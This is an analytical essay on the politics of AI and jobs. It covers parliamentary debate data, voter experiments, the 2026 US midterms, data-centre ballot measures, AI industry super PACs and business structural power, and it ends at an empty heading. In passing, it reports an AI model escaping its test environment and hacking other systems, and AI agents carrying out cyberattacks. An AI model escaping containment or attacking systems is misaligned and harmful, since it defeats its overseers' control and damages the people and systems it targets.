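Most policies that address job losses from AI do not address its safety risks, and vice versa. A model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities can still replace workers, and wage insurance does not depend on whether anyone has tested the model. The exceptions are measures that would slow AI as a whole, such as a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres, though a moratorium would not shut down software that has already replaced workers.

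### What politicians propose when they talk about AI and work

Research on earlier automation led political scientists to expect a debate about compensation. Chueri and Törnberg looked for that debate in speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and found very little of it. Their sample includes the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They could use only countries whose official records link each speech to a speaker, so the sample does not represent all legislatures. They also concentrated on lower houses, which leaves out the US Senate.

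Removing procedural remarks left 1,514,950 speeches. A search in many languages for words connected with AI, automation and algorithms found 19,411 candidates. The search was deliberately broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since irrelevant ones could be discarded later. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified 5,317 of the candidates as concerning work. The link to jobs, pay, skills or working conditions was explicit in 3,076 of these and looser in the rest, for example through productivity.

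Gemini also labelled whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and whether it proposed compensation, training, enablement, or regulation and restriction. It could assign up to two labels of each kind and was not given the speaker's party. As a check, a human coder labelled 538 speeches and agreed with Gemini in 97.8% of cases on whether a speech concerned AI and work. For the proposed responses, agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A second coder labelled 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8%. Errors of this size could hide small differences between parties, but they are very unlikely to explain the main result.

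Enablement made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. A speech that proposed two responses counts twice. The ranking stayed the same when Chueri and Törnberg used only the speeches with an explicit link to work, and also when they left out Singapore and Taiwan, where politicians discuss AI and work the most.

The study has no category for frontier safety rules, so the 21.8% of responses that proposed regulation doesn't measure support for them. When Chueri and Törnberg sorted the regulatory proposals by topic, the largest group (36.1%) was about copyright and protection for artists and the media. Another 27.2% were safeguards against job displacement, 23.7% were about regulation that leaves room for innovation, and 13.0% were about human oversight and software that manages workers. Rules to protect people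 from displacement therefore made up only about 6% of all responses (27.2% of 21.8%). The study also leaves out speeches that never mentioned work, so it can't show how often politicians discuss frontier safety when they aren't discussing jobs.

Compensation came up only 125 times, mostly as income support and otherwise as shorter working hours. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who lose from AI may not yet be numerous enough to form a constituency, which fits the employment figures so far. Another explanation is that many of these countries already pay unemployment benefit whatever the cause of the job loss, so their politicians have less reason to propose a payment specifically for AI. Calls for compensation should grow as losses mount if the first explanation is right, but stay rare until existing benefits prove inadequate if the second is.

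Parties differed more in how they described AI's effect on work than in how often they raised it. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches that expressed a clear view presented AI as a threat to work. Among liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right, 80–86% of such speeches presented it as an opportunity and about a third as a threat, with some presenting it as both. Social democrats presented it as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often.

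Speakers who saw a threat mostly wanted regulation, and those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted enablement. Only the radical left mainly favored regulation. Greens split evenly between the two, and every other party family, including the social democrats, favored enablement. Training was about equally popular everywhere, probably because it commits a party to little, since a course can prepare people either to use AI or to leave a job that AI has taken.

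Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and propose policies to enable it, even after adjusting for party family, country and year. They do not claim that taking office changes a party's position. If it does, opposition parties that now call for limits on AI may drop some of those demands once they govern and are held responsible for economic growth.

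Speeches are also weak evidence about votes and laws. Politicians risk very little by promising investment in a debate, but a bill still has to get past coalition partners, committees, courts and organised interests. A government can pass an important AI law after hardly any debate, or talk about AI for years without passing one. The speeches end in April 2026, so they miss any effect of the cyberattacks that AI agents carried out that summer.

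### What citizens choose

Citizens may want rules that their politicians rarely propose. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country conjoint experiment is good evidence on this because it forced people to choose between proposals. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of an invented proposal to find out how much each one matters. This experiment varied the aim of the rules, whether government authorities or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international.

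Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal's features were combined at random, so a proposal aimed at safety was no more likely than one aimed at innovation to involve government control, for example. If people chose the safety proposals more often, it must have been because of that aim.

The 12-point preference for safety means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. They preferred governments to firms by about 3 percentage points, and international rules to national ones by about the same. These margins are not comparable to the 80% majorities in American polls, because someone who cares about safety may still pick an innovation proposal for its other features.

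The preference for safety was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, neither of which was statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred governments to firms by 10 points, whereas Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This is discouraging for a treaty on frontier models, which the United States and China would most need to sign.

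On workplace AI, people preferred safety as strongly as in the other two fields, by 12 points. But they had no clear preference for whether governments or firms should write the rules, and preferred international rules by only 2 points. Voters who would accept an employer's own code of conduct add little support to a campaign for compulsory tests, because those tests require a government that can overrule companies.

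Respondents may also have understood "safety" in different ways. Before the workplace questions, they read a short text about AI replacing staff in call centres, warehouses and fields like accounting, so some who chose safety may have meant safety from losing a job. None of the three fields concerned testing or controlling the most capable models.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that economic worry increases demand for rules. People who expected workplace AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than people who expected to benefit. This is compatible with the earlier finding that occupation makes no difference, because two accountants can have different expectations. But Lundgren and Tallberg found the same pattern for policing and warfare, so these respondents may simply be more pessimistic about AI in general.

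Citizens' left–right views had little effect on their choices, although parliamentary parties divide roughly along that line. Education and income mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job preferred safety about 8 points less strongly than people with none of the three. Most legislators presumably belong to the first group, which may partly explain why parliaments favor enablement so strongly.

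Americans support frontier safety rules when pollsters ask about them directly. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The survey does not show that worry about jobs produced this support, or that the support would last if jobs became the main subject of AI politics.

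### Do jobs push safety off the agenda or bring it on?

In his early 2025 essay *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht argued that jobs could come to dominate the AI debate and crowd out other concerns. He gave three reasons. First, people notice when they or people they know lose jobs, and the media report unemployment figures prominently. Second, job security strongly influences how people vote. Third, politicians have long experience of promising to protect jobs and have familiar policies ready to use. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal is already available when the problem appears, which gives jobs an advantage over frontier safety.

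Leicht expected every press conference on AI to open with a question about employment, and he expected proposals on other subjects to get fewer headlines and less attention in Congress. His example is the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build computing capacity. Executives promised enormous advances in science and productivity, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. One press conference is weak evidence, but concern about jobs could plausibly displace other proposals because a legislature can handle only so many bills.

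The spillover argument is that attention to jobs leads people to support wider AI rules. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an opinion piece for a British centre-left readership, suggests that public pressure could help end the common belief on the left that AI is only fancy autocomplete. People who have seen AI do a colleague's job may find it easier to believe that AI could do something dangerous. But the article suggests politicians are more likely to chase the public mood, which is closer to Leicht's prediction.

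Some campaigners use spillover as a strategy. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026 and recommends a message in three stages. The message begins with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophe. Focus groups cannot establish whether starting with jobs makes the later stages persuasive.

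*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a larger test, with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity) had the least in every demographic group. This is a good reason to start a campaign with jobs, but also a reason to fear that supporters will lose interest as soon as the campaign turns to anything else.

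The closest experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested a common complaint from the opposite side, that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

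Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The main sign that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

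This counts against the idea that concern is a fixed quantity, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. But the crowding-out at issue here would run in the other direction, with worry about jobs displacing worry about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi chart how every group rated existential risk, including the people who read about present harms, but the statistical tests in their article cover only the effects of headlines about existential risk. The effects may well differ by direction, because participants already considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, and a weaker concern may be easier to displace.

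*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments weigh against the idea that worrying about one AI risk distracts individuals from others, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A committee with limited time has to choose between working on jobs and catastrophic risk, even if voters worry about both.

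Chueri and Törnberg's data allow a rough check on the institutional version. Between 2023 and early 2026, speeches that matched their search for AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of all speeches, and the share of these about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. The remaining AI speeches therefore grew from about 0.87% of all speeches (1.06 × 0.820) to about 1.13% (1.70 × 0.662). Jobs took up more of the AI debate, as Leicht predicted, but politicians did not talk less about other AI topics overall. However, the remaining speeches include false matches from the deliberately broad search, and frontier safety could have received less attention within them.

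Spillover and crowding-out could also happen at different stages. While politicians are still discovering AI as a subject, they can give more speeches about both jobs and safety. Crowding-out is more likely later, when a legislature has time for only one AI bill and has to decide what goes into it.

### Which parties gain by linking jobs to regulation

The contents of that bill depend on what parties expect to gain. In the 2025 essay *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argued that Democrats have much more reason than Republicans to campaign against AI on behalf of workers. Democratic economic populists already attack large corporations, so criticizing AI companies comes naturally to them. Republicans are governing during the AI boom and have appeared in public with the industry's leaders, so they would find it hard to campaign against AI and would risk losing donors if they tried.

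Leicht adds that the workers most exposed to AI tend to be young, urban and Democratic, since office jobs are more exposed than manual ones and junior staff more than senior staff. Republicans could therefore dismiss the job losses as a problem for the other party's voters. They could even present them as part of a good trade, in which the country loses office jobs but gains manual work building data centres, since the construction boom is creating some of those jobs.

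He doubts his own point about exposure, because fear of job loss usually matters more in politics than job loss itself, and fear may not follow exposure closely. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026 suggests that fear and exposure at least differ between the parties in the same direction. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Some of this gap may come from partisanship, since a Republican president is promoting AI. Even so, nearly a third of employed Republicans are worried, which is too many for their party to ignore safely.

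Leicht concludes that it is a mistake to expect job losses to create political support for strong AI regulation. Republicans need to keep voters from believing that protecting jobs requires regulation, and they have an alternative to offer. Democrats have a motive to act, but he notes that few measures against AI would save many jobs. Democrats might well choose whatever sounds toughest on technology companies, which could include frontier safety rules, but only by accident.

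His forecast about Republicans may be too simple. According to LabourList, some people in Trump's movement are moving quickly towards a populist position on AI to benefit from any backlash. In most other countries, the radical right has shown little sign of this. Chueri and Törnberg attribute its enthusiasm for AI to the language these parties already use. Talk of national strength and the danger of falling behind fits easily with calls for faster adoption, but not with calls for rights at work and a stronger voice for employees.

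The radical right's support for AI is surprising because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. It is less surprising if AI threatens different people from those whom robots displaced. A party whose voters are van drivers and bricklayers takes little immediate risk by promoting software that replaces accountants. If so, the radical right would change its position only once AI reached manual work, or once its voters began to fear for their children's careers.

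Social democrats may have more to lose, because their voters now include much of the educated middle class. Their speeches already combine warnings with promises of investment, so a wave of office layoffs could shift the emphasis toward warnings without any change of doctrine. Even then, they might not support limits on advanced AI. The LabourList article describes the extreme risks as serious and predicts a growing backlash, but it warns against restricting AI development because Britain depends heavily on American technology investment. It instead recommends redistributing the gains and protecting workers from shocks.

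## What the 2026 American midterm elections show

In the elections of 3 November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned against data centres, and voters in ten states voted on local measures about them. If economic change from AI affects which rules can pass, these elections should show some sign of it. That effect is hard to isolate, however, because Democrats could expect to gain seats for other reasons. President Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls, according to CBS News' *Live 2026 House election updates* (2026), and many voters were angry about prices.

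### Texas, Georgia and Ohio

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Before the election, Republicans held 218 seats in the House to the Democrats' 214. In the Senate, Democrats had gained seven seats and led 54 to 44 on the morning after the vote, with two races undecided, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

Democrats also won two governorships they had not held for decades. Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, and Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia. Both campaigned partly on a moratorium on data centres, according to a Reuters report cited by The Free Press Journal. Texas matters most to the industry, because GLJ Research expects it to provide about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity that opens by 2030.

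In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50% to 45% after calling him "the face of data centers". As lieutenant governor, Husted had supported tax breaks for data centres and encouraged towns to build them (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Brown won by about 223,000 votes, so data centres decided the race if about 112,000 people, or one voter in 40, switched from Husted to him over the issue. In the Texas Senate race, James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by 12 points, so about 600,000 people, or one voter in 16, would have had to switch. A shift of one in 40 over a single issue is quite possible in a state where one candidate made it central to his campaign, but a shift of one in 16 is much harder to believe.

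Abbott's campaign gives clearer evidence that the issue affected policy. In 2025 he predicted that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he endorsed an audit of data-centre development and announced that the state would stop issuing new permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state still issuing some permits, and that officials then shut down the automatic system. Hinojosa called the pause one "in name only". Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Abbott might have done better if he had changed position earlier and more firmly, but probably would still have lost.

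Abbott changed his policy before anyone had voted, so expecting to lose votes was apparently enough to persuade him. The pressure came from both parties. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor Josh Shapiro restricted data centres after his Republican opponent accused him of being too friendly to technology firms.

### The 41 local measures

Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, lists all 41 local measures on data centres and finds that the side favouring limits won 40 times. Voters passed 27 of the 28 proposed restrictions and rejected all 13 proposals that would have allowed or supported a data centre. The one restriction that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required public hearings before the local government could approve large industrial projects. Many reports said that 40 of 41 measures against data centres passed, which is slightly wrong because only 28 of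 the measures proposed restrictions.

Other counts differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* lists 45 measures, of which 33 had passed by early on 4 November and six more were likely to pass, while five places had published no votes. Those numbers come from *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Redbud includes any measure whose question is about data centres, and treats a count as complete only when every precinct has reported and one side leads by at least two points. Montminy used the election website Ballotpedia's list and updated his results two days after the vote. The gap between 33 and 40 is therefore mostly due to timing, and the gap between 41 and 45 probably comes from using different lists. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two defeats for the side favouring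 limits instead of one. Montminy's count is the easiest to check because it gives the result of each measure.

These 41 places are not a fair sample of American towns. Of the 38 measures Ballotpedia listed by September, 31 reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, so most votes took place where opponents were already organised. Ohio alone held 21. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In NBC News' exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports majority opposition in urban, suburban and rural areas in the states it examined.

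The measures also vary in strength. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote. Four other Ohio communities banned only those using more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ten of the year's 50 measures, including those outside November, were only advisory. According to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), some pauses last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Owners of existing data centres may benefit from new limits, which would mean fewer competitors and higher rents.

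No state held a statewide vote on data centres. A proposed amendment to the Ohio constitution would have banned data centres above 25 megawatts, but its supporters did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They now hope to put it on the ballot in November 2027.

The local votes became law quickly because few institutions could block them. In many of these places, residents needed only enough signatures and a majority of votes. Many more institutions could block a federal testing law, so the same amount of public anger would lead to much less federal legislation.

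### How much AI affected the vote

In exit poll results published by NBC News, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major. The research firm SSRS carried out the polls for a group of television networks and AP, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. ABC News shows about 79,500 respondents for basic questions such as age and sex, but exit polls usually put some questions to only part of the sample, so fewer people may have answered the question about AI.

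Like other direct questions, this one probably makes AI look more important than it was. AI came last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. In an October poll by NBC News, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, Reason reports. Cato cites another October poll, by the New York Times and Siena, in which less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress.

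The exit-poll question also combined AI and data centres in one issue, so a voter who feared for the local water supply and a voter who feared human extinction could both call it crucial while wanting very different laws. Campaigns do not seem to have affected the answers much. The share who called the issue crucial or major was 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi, against 56% nationally. Ohio's share should have been higher if Brown's attacks on data centres had made the issue unusually important to voters there.

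The reasons voters give for their choice are not necessarily what caused it. Someone who decided in spring to vote against Trump's party could honestly call data centres a major factor in November, even though the issue had not changed their vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but that those who did still voted predominantly Republican. For most of these voters, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

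The best evidence that the issue moved votes comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo (2026). Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But the influence may run the other way, since people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may have come to dislike the data centres he praised. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power released this result, so it deserves some caution.

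The parties also gave voters less of a choice on data centres than these figures suggest. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) describes an analysis of more than $45 million in campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres. From January to August, over $22 million of this supported Republicans and over $21 million supported Democrats, and both parties mostly complained about tax breaks and electricity bills. Reason mentions data suggesting that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements did worse than Democrats who did not. Reason suggests that these Democrats could not stand out because their opponents had also turned against data centres. Another possible explanation is that Democrats used the issue most where they expected a difficult race.

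Economic discontent helped to elect the new Congress, but most of it had little to do with AI. CBS News (2026) found that most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been a mistake. *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House* (The Pulse of NH) reports that 62% blamed Trump's policies for high prices. *Reason* argues that anger about data centres is partly anger about prices, since voters worry most about their electricity bills. That is plausible, but it makes AI only one of several causes of the discontent. The election may therefore change which AI rules are feasible mainly because of tariffs, a war and an unpopular president, which would not support the claim that AI-driven economic change shapes what is feasible.

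### Few opponents mentioned jobs

The election gives little support to a version of the shaping claim based on lost jobs. In the August survey, opponents of data centres also explained their opposition in their own words. The most common reason was the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility costs (10%). The article includes no separate category for jobs. Some people may have mentioned jobs in answers it does not describe, but presumably not many, or it would have included them.

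Most voters expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, with 62% saying so in a February poll by the firm Cygnal (2026). Brookings suggests that opposing data centres has become a way to express fear of job losses. Workers can do little to stop an employer from using AI, but residents can object to a building permit. In support of this, CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres nearby. But few opponents of data centres seem to have cited fear for their jobs in the August survey, although they could have done so.

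When jobs come up, the complaint is more often that data centres create too few to justify their tax breaks. This is an objection to a bad deal for the town, and it would apply equally to a large warehouse with few workers.

The evidence is stronger for a broader version of the shaping claim that includes rising electricity bills. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by MPR News, 77% of Americans were concerned about data centres raising electricity costs, though only 10% mentioned utility costs without prompting in the August survey. The concentration of wealth may matter too. About seven in ten voters told ABC's pollsters that the economic system favours the wealthy, and these voters backed Democrats by about three to one, though they may not have been thinking of AI.

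Even the broader version does not explain most of the opposition. People who object to noise or the use of scarce water would object even if AI had no effect on wages, prices or wealth. The election took place with unemployment at about 4%, so it is poor evidence of how voters would react to large job losses.

### Two AI campaign funds

AI investors and companies spent heavily on opposite sides of these elections. Each side organised a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The two networks are Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, and Public First, which followed a few months later. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit and HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises the Intercept's analysis of federal campaign records.

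| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to make their own |
| Main backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

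Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It should expect about 41 of the 48 to win (38 + 3.2) even if its spending has no effect. The success rate therefore reflects how cautiously a network chose its candidates more than how much its spending achieved.

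Candidates who win with a donor's help may still not vote for the donor's policy. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, advocates federal guardrails on AI. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The money may still buy access to lawmakers, which helps an industry that mostly wants to stop or weaken bills.

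The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $13 million for him according to campaign records, or $15 million according to NDTV Profit. With 85% of the vote counted, he trailed Micah Lasher 39% to 35%. Lasher had the support of New York's governor and the retiring congressman, and a separate super PAC with backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Leading the Future's spending may have made the difference, but so may any of Lasher's other advantages. Some observers think Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry.

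The victory hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. Both networks then did little in the general election, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested races by late October, according to the Intercept's analysis. One exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. These events suggest that public hostility limited what the industry could achieve by spending on visible contests, though companies have other ways to influence governments.

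Reports of the donations conflict mostly because they measure different things. HR NEWS puts the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future at $25 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $50 million, but that figure covers all of the Brockmans' political donations. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, while their political donations in this election totaled $116 million.

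Anthropic's share is easy to misreport because the company gave money to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not be used on elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. HR NEWS reports that the company gave $20 million, but cites Wikipedia for that number. The table shows higher total spending by the two networks than the Intercept's analysis, which found a combined $50.7 million in the primaries. The Intercept counted direct spending on races, whereas Public First's total is its own figure and may include other activities.

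### Whether federal law should override state law

The two networks disagree most about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants a single national framework to replace differing state rules. Public First opposes overriding state laws and supports requiring frontier AI companies to disclose more about their work.

The case for preemption is that developers build models for the whole country, so a strict law in one state can become a national rule. Cato worries for this reason about laws made in Denver, Sacramento or Albany, since voters elsewhere have no say in them. The case against preemption is that Congress might cancel the state laws and put little in their place. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS, cited by HR NEWS, call "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their AI laws.

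The effect of a federal law therefore depends largely on what it contains. A law that only overrode state laws would remove the few binding rules that exist, while one that also required independent testing could be stricter than anything it replaced. Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, which would leave companies with differing rules but guarantee some protection everywhere.

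The election leaves each party able to block the other. Senate Democrats have more than enough votes to stop a bill that only overrides state AI laws, and Republicans have enough to stop a federal safety bill. If nothing passes, the state laws remain and will probably multiply, since state legislatures introduced over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions. Leading the Future's donors lose more from this deadlock than Public First's do, so they have a reason to accept some federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, and Democrats are in a stronger position to demand those rules.

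### Since the election

By early December the election had changed politicians' incentives much more than it had changed federal law. Before the vote, the Republican Senate campaign committee had warned the technology industry that if Husted lost, politicians across the country would become wary of data centres. He lost, and so did Abbott. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about beating China in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

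Some Democrats describe the result as a mandate. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants to make protecting jobs and lives from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas to technology executives. Investigations are the easiest of these promises to keep, because a committee majority can demand documents and hold hearings without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. The new House will also include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

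Trump has not changed course. Days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, which would increase the pressure to build them at home. Governors can act without him because states issue many of the permits. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium in Texas but does not take office until January. Most of the rules voters have already changed are local. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) lists further town votes due in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December.

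Most of these new incentives concern data centres, and a politician can respond to them without supporting frontier safety rules such as mandatory model testing. For example, ending a tax break or making data centres pay for their own electricity would satisfy many of the voters who complained.

The clearest gain for frontier safety rules is in the Senate. Democrats went from 47 seats to 54, so they need six Republican votes to end debate on a bill, down from 13. Overriding a veto would still take 13 Republican senators, down from 20, if every Democrat voted in favour.

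## Wealth, investment and the power of AI companies

Growing wealth gives AI companies more reason to spend on politics, even though the industry's campaign money achieved little in November. Suppose a safety rule would lower the value of any AI company by 1%. A company worth $20 billion would lose $200 million, so a $50 million campaign against the rule would break even if it raised the chance of defeating the rule by 25 percentage points. A company worth $2 trillion would lose $20 billion, so the same campaign would break even if it raised that chance by 0.25 percentage points.

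Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) gives a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic's stock-market flotation. The more a company is worth, the more reason it has to spend money opposing a rule that would reduce its value, though Anthropic itself finances the side that wants stricter rules. This incentive doesn't depend on public opinion, so a rule can become harder to pass while 80% of voters still support it. The rule's supporters have no matching reason to spend more, because everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a disaster and hardly anyone could recover the cost of a campaign.

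### Instrumental and structural power

*Structural Power without the Structure* (Kalaitzake 2022) defines structural power as the capacity of business to influence policy indirectly because private owners of capital make most investment decisions. Officials want jobs and growth, which need investment, so they consider how investors will react before they decide. A company can have structural power without taking any political action, whereas it gains instrumental power by donating, lobbying or advertising.

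One way to separate instrumental power from structural power is to imagine that a company closes its lobbying office and stops all donations, but invests exactly as before. It would lose its instrumental power but keep its structural power.

The bank rescues of 2008 are close to a pure case of structural power. Woll (2016) compared how governments in several countries negotiated with their banks, and found that differences in lobbying could not explain why some rescues were more generous to the banks than others. Banks did best where they failed to act collectively. Governments could not let the financial system collapse, so where the banks did not arrange a joint rescue, the state paid for one.

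The cryptocurrency industry is close to the opposite case. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections and became the model for the AI industry's own fund, according to HR NEWS. US economic growth does not depend on crypto investment, so whatever Fairshake achieved came almost entirely from instrumental power.

AI companies have both kinds of power. The failure of their visible campaign spending therefore says little about how much influence they have left.

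### Lindblom's prison and Culpepper's quiet politics

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in "The Market as Prison" (1982). *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises the argument. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't order anyone to build a factory or hire more staff, so it has to offer inducements. The market imprisons policy in the sense that a reform that makes investment less attractive is punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy, even if nobody intends the punishment. Farrelly's example is doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like the idea, but no party that expects to govern will propose it, for fear of job losses and capital flight.

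Lindblom's critics object that governments pass plenty of rules that businesses dislike. Kalaitzake describes a newer group of scholars, among them Woll and Pepper Culpepper, who treat structural power as something that varies with the company, the country and what officials believe. In their view, businesses and governments depend on each other. Kalaitzake defends part of the older theory, arguing that market pressure can set outer limits on what a government will consider, while politics determines which option it chooses within those limits. For AI, this could mean that no finance minister seriously considers a three-year pause in development, while the choice between a strict and a lenient reporting law stays open. Such limits are notoriously hard to study, as he concedes, because an option that nobody proposed leaves no record.

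*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to mass layoffs, yet the public rarely pays attention to the rules. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed away, and organised managers got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes their success to superior lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, rather than to campaign donations.

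The book's main finding is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", as Culpepper's chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) puts it. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Conflicts of interest at accounting firms had been a dull technical subject, but once the public cared about them, managers could no longer control the outcome.

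The two theories lead to different forecasts for AI. If AI companies have influence mainly because the public isn't paying attention, the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 and the election that followed should have weakened that influence considerably. If their influence comes mainly from investment, public attention should matter less, because voters who pay close attention still want jobs and have savings to lose.

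### How much the American economy depends on AI

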